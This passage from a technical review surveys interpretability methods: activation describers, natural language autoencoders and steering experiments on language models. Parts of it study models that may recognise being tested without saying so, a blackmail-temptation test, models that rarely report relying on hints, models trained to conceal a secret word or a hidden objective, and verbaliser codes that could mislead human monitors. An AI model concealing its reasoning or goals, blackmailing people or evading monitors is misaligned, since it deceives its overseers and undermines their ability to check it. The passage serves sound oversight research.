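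For features of Llama 3.3 70B, a model wrote texts from each description, and the test measured how many activated the feature at all. The rate was 69.7% for the best adapter's descriptions and 50.0% for the original labels. The adapter had six attempts per feature, so the fairer comparison is with the original label plus five paraphrases, which reached 60.4%. An adapter can beat the labels it learned from because it fits thousands of them at once, and their individual errors partly cancel out. One held-out feature shared the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" with 50 others, and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated it. The adapter described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and all the texts written from that description activated it.

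Pepper and colleagues also tried adapters on ordinary activations, using questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the city where the author of *The Republic* was born, a model presumably has to get from the book to Plato, then to Athens. The researchers took 500 questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly straight away, and described its activations at every layer and token. The middle step appeared in at least one description for 91.0% of the questions with an adapter, compared with 56.4% without one.

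Requiring only at least one description to name the middle step is a lenient test. For questions where both methods succeeded, the adapter named the middle step in only 4.3% of its descriptions. The describer could also name Plato after extracting only the title *The Republic* from the activation, because it can supply the author itself. Linear probes, which are linear functions trained on activations, have much less ability to supply such facts. They found the middle step for 85.6% of the questions, which makes it more likely that the activations did contain it.

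### Does a model explain itself best?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, meaning that it can learn to explain them better than another model can. They finetuned several models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using feature labels as training data, and tested them on 1,550 held-out features. They also tested them on full activations and on differences between the activations from two similar prompts, neither of which appeared in training.

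The first score in this table is a judge's rating, out of 100, of how well a description matches the existing label. The others are simulation scores, which are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Describer | Match with label | Features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
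| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 8-billion-parameter model beats the 70-billion-parameter one, as privileged access predicts. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model, explains Llama 3.1 8B just as well as Llama 3.1 8B does. The 70-billion-parameter model also improves a lot when the researchers first train the projection matrix, which converts the small model's vectors to the larger model's size, to line up the two models' activations. Li and colleagues conclude that a model explains another model's activations well when its own are similar. That seems right, and it is a weaker claim than self-knowledge. A model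 is the most obvious match for itself, but another model can also describe it well if it already uses roughly the same directions for the same things.

The match greatly reduces the labelling needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3 8B. In one, they replaced an activation with the one from a different prompt, and the describer had to predict whether and how the output would change. Qwen got 64.0% exactly right and Llama 54.1%. In the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, and Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0% on the first experiment and 8.9% on the second. The hint result is useful because models rarely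 report relying on a hint. However, a copy of Qwen may partly be predicting its own answer to the question without the hint, which it could do with no insight into how it uses hints.

Other describers, called activation oracles, learn to answer questions about whole activations. They are trained on questions with known answers, such as which tokens come before or after the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the public oracles for Qwen3 models and found that they often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but made-up details when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle infers the nearby words and paraphrases them. This is of little use to an investigator who already has the text.

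### How a natural language autoencoder works

Labels and known answers only cover what researchers thought to ask about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduces a method that needs neither for its main stage of training. The method trains two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z of a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce h from z alone. If it succeeds, z must have contained enough information to reconstruct h.

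Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one where h was recorded. Training then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. Scale each to length one.
2. For the warm start, cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Finetune the verbaliser to produce this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.
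3. Drop Claude's lists. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation, and use reinforcement learning to favour those with the smallest reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstructor's output.
4. At each step, also train the reconstructor to get closer to h from the new descriptions.

A KL divergence penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Without the warm start, some early runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

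The usual measure of progress is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the squared error from always guessing the average activation h̄. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the squared error from guessing h̄.

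Training and using the verbaliser both take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes around 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token of a long transcript is impractical.

The descriptions can suggest causes of a model's behaviour that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian at a point in the prompt before "vodka", the only obvious cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a problem in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is one of the more convincing results in the paper because the existence of the bad data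 doesn't depend on whether the verbaliser is trustworthy.

### Editing a description to change the output

A description that captures something the model uses should also work in reverse. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions pointed to a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. With Δ as the difference between the two outputs, they steered the model at that one token:

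h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

When the steering strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were barely coherent. Replacing the activation entirely with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

Since the edited text contained "mouse", Δ might make that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit mentioned no particular answer. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering at one token of the system prompt made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. However, the behaviour was fragile,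 and the researchers couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest a more modest reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model reacts as it would to a prompt with that content. The experiments show that the reconstructor can translate a change in wording into a direction that the model responds to, but they are less informative about whether the original description was correct. A "rabbit" to "mouse" vector might make the model write about mice even if it had no plan to write "rabbit". Trying the same vector at tokens where the descriptions mention no plan would help test this.

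### Which claims to believe

Descriptions often contain confabulations, which are specific claims that nothing in the activation or its context supports. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into claims and check them against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that, for Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes passed this check, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

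Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried two ways of telling true claims from false ones without looking at the text. First, they deleted a claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual claims were so noisy that they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier. Second, they described each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

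Repetition is a sensible filter, but neighbouring activations are similar, so the verbaliser could repeat the same mistake across them. Both checks also concern claims about the text, which a reader could look up anyway. Readers have no such way to check a claim that the model suspects a trick, and that claim might be more or less reliable than one about Korean history.

### Evaluation awareness

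Fraser-Taliente and colleagues most wanted to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested without writing so. They described 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts, and counted the transcript as aware if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it:

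- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 coding transcripts from real use (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested.
- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, using vectors obtained without the autoencoder. On all six evaluations tried, the measure rose or fell as expected.
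- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on each, although several of the changes were within the noise.

The results of three different manipulations agree, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the 4% floor is uncertain. It comes from two cases out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation at 6% is not clearly above it. Rare errors also add up, because any one of 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per description would flag 4% of transcripts.

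In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure also found less awareness than the model expressed in writing. This is partly because it samples only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, but even the tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of "artificial prompt" or "benchmark format" would respond to all three manipulations in the same way as a belief about being tested. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, some descriptions named the benchmark. A model could recognise the format without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. The evidence supports the claim that the model represents something that distinguishes tests from real use. That is useful to an auditor, but it doesn't establish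 that the model believes it is being tested.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

A more basic problem with the training objective underlies these disputes. Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description is sufficient to identify the activation, not that the description is true of it. Suppose that only one activation in a collection comes from a text about a sports injury, in which a runner hurts her knee. The description "A footballer breaks his leg" would be enough to pick out that activation, and a reconstructor could learn to approximate the vector from it, even though every detail is wrong.

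Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found much the same in practice. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026), he trained a describer and a reconstructor on Qwen3 8B. When he described 1,000 activations and reconstructed each from its description, the closest original activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But a description could still get names and objects wrong, such as Sarah giving away marbles when the text had Alice giving apples to Bob.

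To measure what the descriptions leave out, Chalnev had GPT-5 answer yes/no questions from them and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations:

| Question | Linear probe | GPT-5 with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
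| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The comparison favours the probes, because each was trained for one question while the description had to cover everything. Training on multilingual text also raised the language score to 78.5%. Arithmetic gives clearer evidence that the descriptions miss information. On problems with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the answer's first digit from the activation, but the descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time and never contained the full answer. They mostly mentioned common numbers such as 5, 10 and 12. Chalnev also warns that if the describer can infer the problem from the activation, it may solve it and report an answer that the model hadn't reached.

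Zhang and Turner tested whether descriptions need to be true for activations to be reconstructed from them. They repeated Anthropic's procedure on Qwen 2.5 7B, and also trained a version in which Claude's warm-start lists were deliberately false. After reinforcement learning, the version trained on false lists had an FVE of 0.68, nearly the same as the normal version's 0.70. A judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal version's. The normal version's share had been 21% after the warm start, before reinforcement learning.

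The false descriptions still contained some accurate information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up, and much of the reconstruction depends on that word. When Zhang and Turner trained a version on only the last paragraph of each list, which describes the final token, it reached 0.67. Training does remove useless material. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every list in the warm start, and the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, but a false claim is harder to remove if the reconstructor has learned to use it.

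*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) draws on emergent communication, the study of how agents develop a shared code, to prove that no reconstruction score can rule out a code that misleads human readers. If a verbaliser swaps the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, the reconstructions and their scores stay the same, but a human reader gets the animals wrong. The same holds for any reversible recoding of the text. The proof doesn't show whether training produces such codes.

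There is some evidence that the verbalisers mostly don't use private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and FVE fell only slightly. That makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true, because translation preserves false claims too. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the usual score with one from an independent reconstructor, which could not have learned patterns specific to a particular verbaliser.

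Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn. For each of 96 conversations with Qwen 2.5 7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B, he had a language model write one true account of some aspect of the conversation and eight false ones. The false accounts either came from other conversations or were copies of the true one with one or two claims changed. Different readers then ranked the accounts. He scored each reader by its gain, where 0% means doing no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation and 100% means always ranking the true account first.

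Readers who had to tell one conversation from another had gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. When the alternatives were accounts with altered claims, a language model reading the descriptions had a gain of only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Its gain was 19% with an activation oracle's answers and at most 7% with the logit lens, so the difficulty isn't limited to autoencoders.

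The conversation is always the better source for what was said in it, so a describer is more valuable for learning about the model's processing. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether descriptions show whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of the information from them. These tests used small models, and Opus 4.6's descriptions did mention the reward for even numbers. Still, when a description doesn't mention something, that is poor evidence that the activation lacks the information.

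### Flow-NLA

The edited descriptions are one reply to the objection, because the rabbit and reward experiments test the model's behaviour as well as the reconstruction. Agents with an autoencoder also did better at auditing a model with a hidden objective. But these results support only particular descriptions, and the training objective still doesn't reward descriptions for being true. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, try to improve the objective.

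They first measured the problem more carefully, using two judges. One splits a description into claims and checks each against the text the model had read. Assertion risk is the share of claims that the text contradicts or doesn't support, and token coverage is the share of the description those claims take up. The other judge, which doesn't see the text, counts writing defects such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three different names, all wrong.

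Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models. An index combining assertion risk and writing defects rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training in their Claude models. In both studies, the descriptions also became more informative.

Lek and colleagues point out that ordinary reconstruction ignores some true information. Suppose an activation has length one and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖. With no description, the four directions average to zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbaliser gets no reward for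 the description.

Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

xₜ = aₜh + bₜε, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and its share grows with bₜ. Suppose the activation points right, but the noise has pushed the copy halfway between right and up. The best guess without a description lies between the two, but the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor rule out up and recover the original direction. The verbaliser's reward is the reconstructor's success at removing noise, added up over a wide range of noise levels. In this example, the reward for "horizontal" is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) higher than the reward for an uninformative description.

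This table compares the results with those of the original method. Classification is a judge's accuracy on 12 kinds of question about the text, and behaviour is the judge's F1 score at predicting whether the model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification. In both cases the judge sees only the description.

| Model | Method | Classification | Behaviour | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Defects per description |
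|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 79.7% | 74.9% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Original | 84.2% | 82.4% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Original | 77.5% | 73.6% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

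Flow-NLA reduces assertion risk by 9 to 17 percentage points with little loss of usefulness, apart from a four-point drop in predicting Apertus's behaviour. But 61% to 73% of the claims are still unsupported. Some of these may be true. For example, a correct description of a model's plan to end a line with "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word isn't in the text yet.

It's also unclear why the method works. The example with four directions explains how the original reward can miss true information, but not why the new one should discourage false names. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favor unsupported wording, and that other differences between the training runs make it hard to attribute the improvement to the objective alone. Flow-NLA seems to improve the descriptions, but the objection still applies, because a false description earns a reward if it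 helps remove noise.

### Describing the difference a finetune makes

An autoencoder describes everything in an activation, but someone studying a finetune wants only what the finetune added. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) therefore subtracted the original model's activations from the finetuned model's and gave the verbaliser the difference. They tested this on "Taboo" models, which are trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of these models, and further reinforcement learning on activation differences improved the results on models held out from that training.

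The extra training makes sense, since a difference between two activations doesn't look much like an activation. Li and colleagues' describers, which were trained on neither, also did worse on differences than on full activations. But when a finetune's effect is unknown, a plausible word in the description could reflect a real change or be a confabulation.

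## Testing a description by intervention

To test whether a plausible word in a description is a confabulation, a researcher can change the component while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the description implies. Interventions can also test what a component promotes and whether the model depends on it, which scores on held-out text mostly don't test.

### Predicting first

A description is easy to defend after the fact. If strengthening a "German text" component makes the model write about beer, a researcher who likes the label may decide that beer is German enough. The prediction therefore has to come first. For a rank-one component with that label, which adds the vector b multiplied by the activation a·x, the procedure could look like this:

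1. Write down what should change and what shouldn't. For example, removing the component should raise the model's error on German by a stated amount and leave English, French and Dutch nearly unchanged.
2. Choose the intervention. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to a typical value. Steering adds a multiple of b. Replacement gives the component its activation from another text, or swaps in a different component.
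3. Set the strength on prompts that play no part in the final test.
4. Run matched controls, such as a random direction of equal norm (length) and a component with another label, say "legal text".
5. Measure the predicted effect and the side effects, using a judge who doesn't know which output came from which intervention.

Adding a random direction shows what any push of that size would do. This control is easy to pass, because later layers probably respond only weakly to most random directions. A component with a different label is a harder control. If strengthening the "legal text" component produces just as much German, the first label doesn't describe anything specific to its component. Vectors of equal length can also change the predictions by very different amounts, so it helps to run a second comparison at equal KL divergence, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did.

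No single intervention strength suits every component. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoder features need different strengths to produce the same change in behaviour. How closely similar features crowd a feature's direction partly predicts the strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In one of the models tested, though, crowding predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all. Researchers still have to try several strengths, and the best result will look too good unless they measure it again on new prompts.

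Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, follow most of this procedure. They asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features of Gemma 2 9B. To test a choice, they generated three answers to each prompt: one from the unmodified model, one with the feature added and one with a random direction of equal norm added. GPT-4o rated the unlabelled answers from 0 to 4 for how far they expressed the concept. The score is

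steering = 100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unmodified, T_random)) / 4)

where T is an average rating. With ratings of 2.5 for the feature, 0.5 for the unmodified model and 0.7 for the random direction, the score is 45. GPT-4o also rated whether each answer still followed the instruction and flagged broken text. Tan and colleagues report these side effects separately, so a high steering score doesn't guarantee a usable answer.

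The best agent's features distinguished texts with the concept from near misses and unrelated texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring 92.9 out of 100 against the experts' 98.9. But they scored only 31.5 on steering, against 57.8 for the experts' features. The agents could measure activations while searching but couldn't try steering, so they chose features based on what the features detect, which turned out to be a poor guide to what the features promote.

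### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour by checking whether the behaviour suffers without it. Steering tests whether turning the component up is sufficient to produce the behaviour while the rest of the model runs as usual. A stricter test of sufficiency removes everything else, as Masiak and colleagues did when they removed the rest of a LoRA. An intervention is specific if it doesn't change other behaviours, so testing specificity requires measurements on tasks that the description doesn't mention.

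Here are made-up results for three components, all labeled "German text":

| Component | Extra loss on German when ablated | Extra loss on English when ablated | Answers in German when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.01 | 70% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5% |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00 | 65% |

Component A behaves as its label suggests. The model relies on B for German, but relies on it just as much for English. C can make the model write German, but the model can also write German without it. Readers could not tell A from B if a paper reported only the first column, or A from C if it reported only the last.

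The effect of an ablation also depends on the value the component is set to. Suppose a component's activation is 7 on German text and 5 on everything else. Setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers have always received, which could damage the model's performance on every language. Setting it to 5 removes only the information that the text is German. This is why Quirke and colleagues held their neurons at the average for English text.

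Interventions can't be expected to be perfectly specific. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, point out that a space with d dimensions has at most d perpendicular directions. A model that represents more than d concepts must let some of their directions overlap. If the directions for "German" and "formal" have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving the activation by 10 along the first also moves it by 3 along the second.

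Gao and colleagues argue that overlap also explains why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They say researchers can estimate how sensitive a prompt is overall, but not whether a given vector will strengthen or weaken the concept there. An average effect of 50% could mean a moderate change on every prompt or a complete change on half of them, so a useful report includes how much the effect varies across prompts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats stability across contexts and the spread of unwanted effects as separate properties of a feature, and examines whether statistics that take little compute can predict them.

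### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions that an explanation has to meet before anyone can call it faithful to the model. The first is agreement. The explanation must predict the effect of an intervention without anyone running it, and the prediction must be close to the result:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change in a token's logit, Δℓ is the observed change and ξ is the tolerance. The second condition is validity, which requires that training has prepared the model for the altered state. For instance, deleting a word is valid in a model trained on texts with masked words. For edits to a concept, Madsen and colleagues interpret validity as staying within the concept's normal range of activations.

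Testing for agreement requires a predicted effect size, which most descriptions don't give. "Promotes German words," for example, predicts only the direction of the effect. The size can be calculated from the weights. If b raises the logit of "Haus" relative to "house" by 0.5 per unit of activation, and the activation is 6, then ablation should lower the difference by 3. With a tolerance of 0.3, an observed drop of 2.8 counts as agreement and a drop of 0.5 doesn't.

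A drop of 0.5 in the logit difference wouldn't prove the label wrong, because another component may have compensated for the ablation. Suppose a later component promotes German words only when nothing earlier has done so. With the first component active, this backup adds nothing and the logit difference is 3, which gives "Haus" a probability of 0.95 in a vocabulary of just these two words. When the first component is ablated, the backup adds 2.5 and the probability is still 0.92. Removing both lowers it to 0.5. Ablating either one alone barely changes the probability, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would find neither necessary.

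One way to look for a backup is to ablate the component while holding all later components at their original activations, which stops a backup from responding. If the logit difference now falls by 3, the component was contributing to it and something else normally compensates when the component is removed. The other way is to remove the component and its suspected backups together. Their combined effect has to be measured directly because individual effects don't always add. VPD's training goes much further, requiring that unimportant parts be removable in every combination.

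Strong steering tends to be an invalid test of a description. Most language models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. If an activation has length 100 and the researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 500, rescaling shrinks the original activation, which carries the information about the prompt, to about a fifth of its usual size. The model may then write German because b promotes German, or it may produce odd text because too little information about the question remains. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), stronger steering made answers follow their instructions less well for every method. In the earlier layers, the steered concept also began to appear less often once the strength passed a certain point.

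An effect that appears only at 50 times the normal activation, as with the reasoning LoRA on Qwen, is poor evidence of what the component does in ordinary use. Staying within the observed range helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. An activation of 6 may be normal in German text but abnormal in an English recipe, where the other components are in a state that never occurs with it. The most convincing effects appear at ordinary strengths and grow smoothly as the strength increases.

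An explanation that meets both conditions can still have the wrong description. For example, the concept labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. To catch such errors, the researcher has to make predictions from the description as well as from the weights.

### The Dallas experiment

In the best-known test of this kind, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, without naming the state. They drew an attribution graph, which maps how features contribute to one another and to the answer on a single prompt. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

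Šekrst and Geld use this case as their standard for a good check, because the graph was only a hypothesis and the swap could have refuted it. If the model had still answered "Austin", it either didn't depend on the Texas feature or had another way to reach the answer. If it had answered "Paris" or written nonsense, at least one of the labels would have been in doubt. The labels implied one specific answer out of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and damage to the model was unlikely to produce that answer by chance.

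However, the features belong to a substitute model trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts, a complication Šekrst and Geld also discuss. The answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself, so a substitute that badly misrepresented Claude's computation would probably have made wrong predictions. But the experiment can't show that Claude has a part that corresponds exactly to the Texas feature.

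The single swap could also have worked because the first feature promotes the word "Austin" and the second promotes "Sacramento", and neither has much to do with states. A second question would distinguish between the two explanations. If the features represent states, the same swap should change the answer to "What is the largest city in the state containing Dallas?" from Houston to Los Angeles. If the second feature only promotes the word "Sacramento", the swap should produce "Sacramento" again.

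### Swapping whole groups of features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on groups of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, with several questions per swap. For each prompt, they took the most active features in every layer and linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations over the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens and called each remaining connected group a module.

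Removing the module for China from a prompt about its capital cut the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to below 5% and made other capitals more likely, with "Madrid" at 39%. Removing the module for capitals instead left "Beijing" at 6%. The researchers then removed one country's module and strengthened another's. When they replaced China with Nigeria in this way, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". Across ten countries, such swaps produced the new country's correct capital 98% of the time, its currency 93% and its language 96%, which couldn't happen if a country's module only promoted one word, such as "Abuja" for Nigeria.

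The results were worse on other tasks. These are the success rates for swapping the concept (a country or word), the relation (such as "capital of" or "French for") and both:

| Task | Concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A failed intervention can help correct a label. When Deng and colleagues swapped in the module for "sink" and asked for the past tense, the model wrote "sought" in one case and "slid" in another. They suggest that the module may represent words beginning with "s". Ablating the module might well have disrupted answers about "sink" without revealing that the label was wrong.

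Deng and colleagues also measured specificity by removing the modules for one task and testing the model on all three tasks. Before the removal, the model answered every question correctly. When they tested it on the task whose modules they had removed, they left out questions that overlapped with those modules.

| Modules removed | Country facts | Translation | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
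| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country modules are highly specific by this measure, but the verb modules aren't, since removing them did about as much harm to translation as to other verb questions.

Changing only the most influential feature for each concept and relation in the country task gave success rates of 83%, 83% and 75%, well below those for whole modules. This is consistent with several features serving the same function, so that the others still have their effect when one is changed. But the comparison doesn't isolate redundancy, because changing a whole module is also a larger intervention.

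Two details make the country results somewhat less impressive. The researchers chose those modules partly by checking which ablations changed the answers sensibly, then tested the swaps with reworded prompts about the same countries and facts. Also, whenever they edited features, they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. A good control would insert the reconstruction without editing any features.

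The existing automatic labels were little help in finding the modules. None of the modules from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose label mentioned Spain, and some features in the modules for translation languages had labels about programming. Searching the labels for "Spain" would have missed features the model used to answer questions about Spain.

### Scoring many labels by steering

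AxBench tests labels on a larger scale. Wu and colleagues took 500 labels of sparse autoencoder features for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They then tried to make the model work each labelled concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

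score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and one with a zero anywhere gets 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others. They also measured how well most of the methods detect the concept in text, as an AUC:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
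| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA trained on the concept | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| The labelled feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The score of 0.165 is very low. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero for containing the concept, following the instruction or fluency, so at most about one answer in six avoided a zero on all three. The next row is more informative for anyone writing descriptions, because choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than the features.

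The success of prompting and LoRA is not evidence against any particular label, because neither method uses the feature that the label describes. A prompt works because the model can interpret its words, and a LoRA works because it is trained on examples of the concept. Their success does show that the model can express these concepts and that the judge can recognise them, so a lack of either ability does not explain the features' low scores. A feature can still score badly because its label is wrong, because it detects the concept without promoting it, or because the strength needed ruins the answer. The separate scores for concept, instruction and fluency help to tell these explanations apart.

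In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They labelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them with the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept up to 50 of the best-matching feature-tag pairs for each site. They chose a separate steering strength for each pair and tested it on held-out answers. On several sites, the features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRAs but below prompting.

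This is good evidence that some features promote the concepts in their labels. On the concept score alone, the features scored nearly as high as prompting, which wouldn't happen if the labels were wrong. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the old labels, so the tags may be easier, and a LoRA trained on them might also have scored higher. The pipeline keeps only the best matches, so its results don't represent a typical feature.

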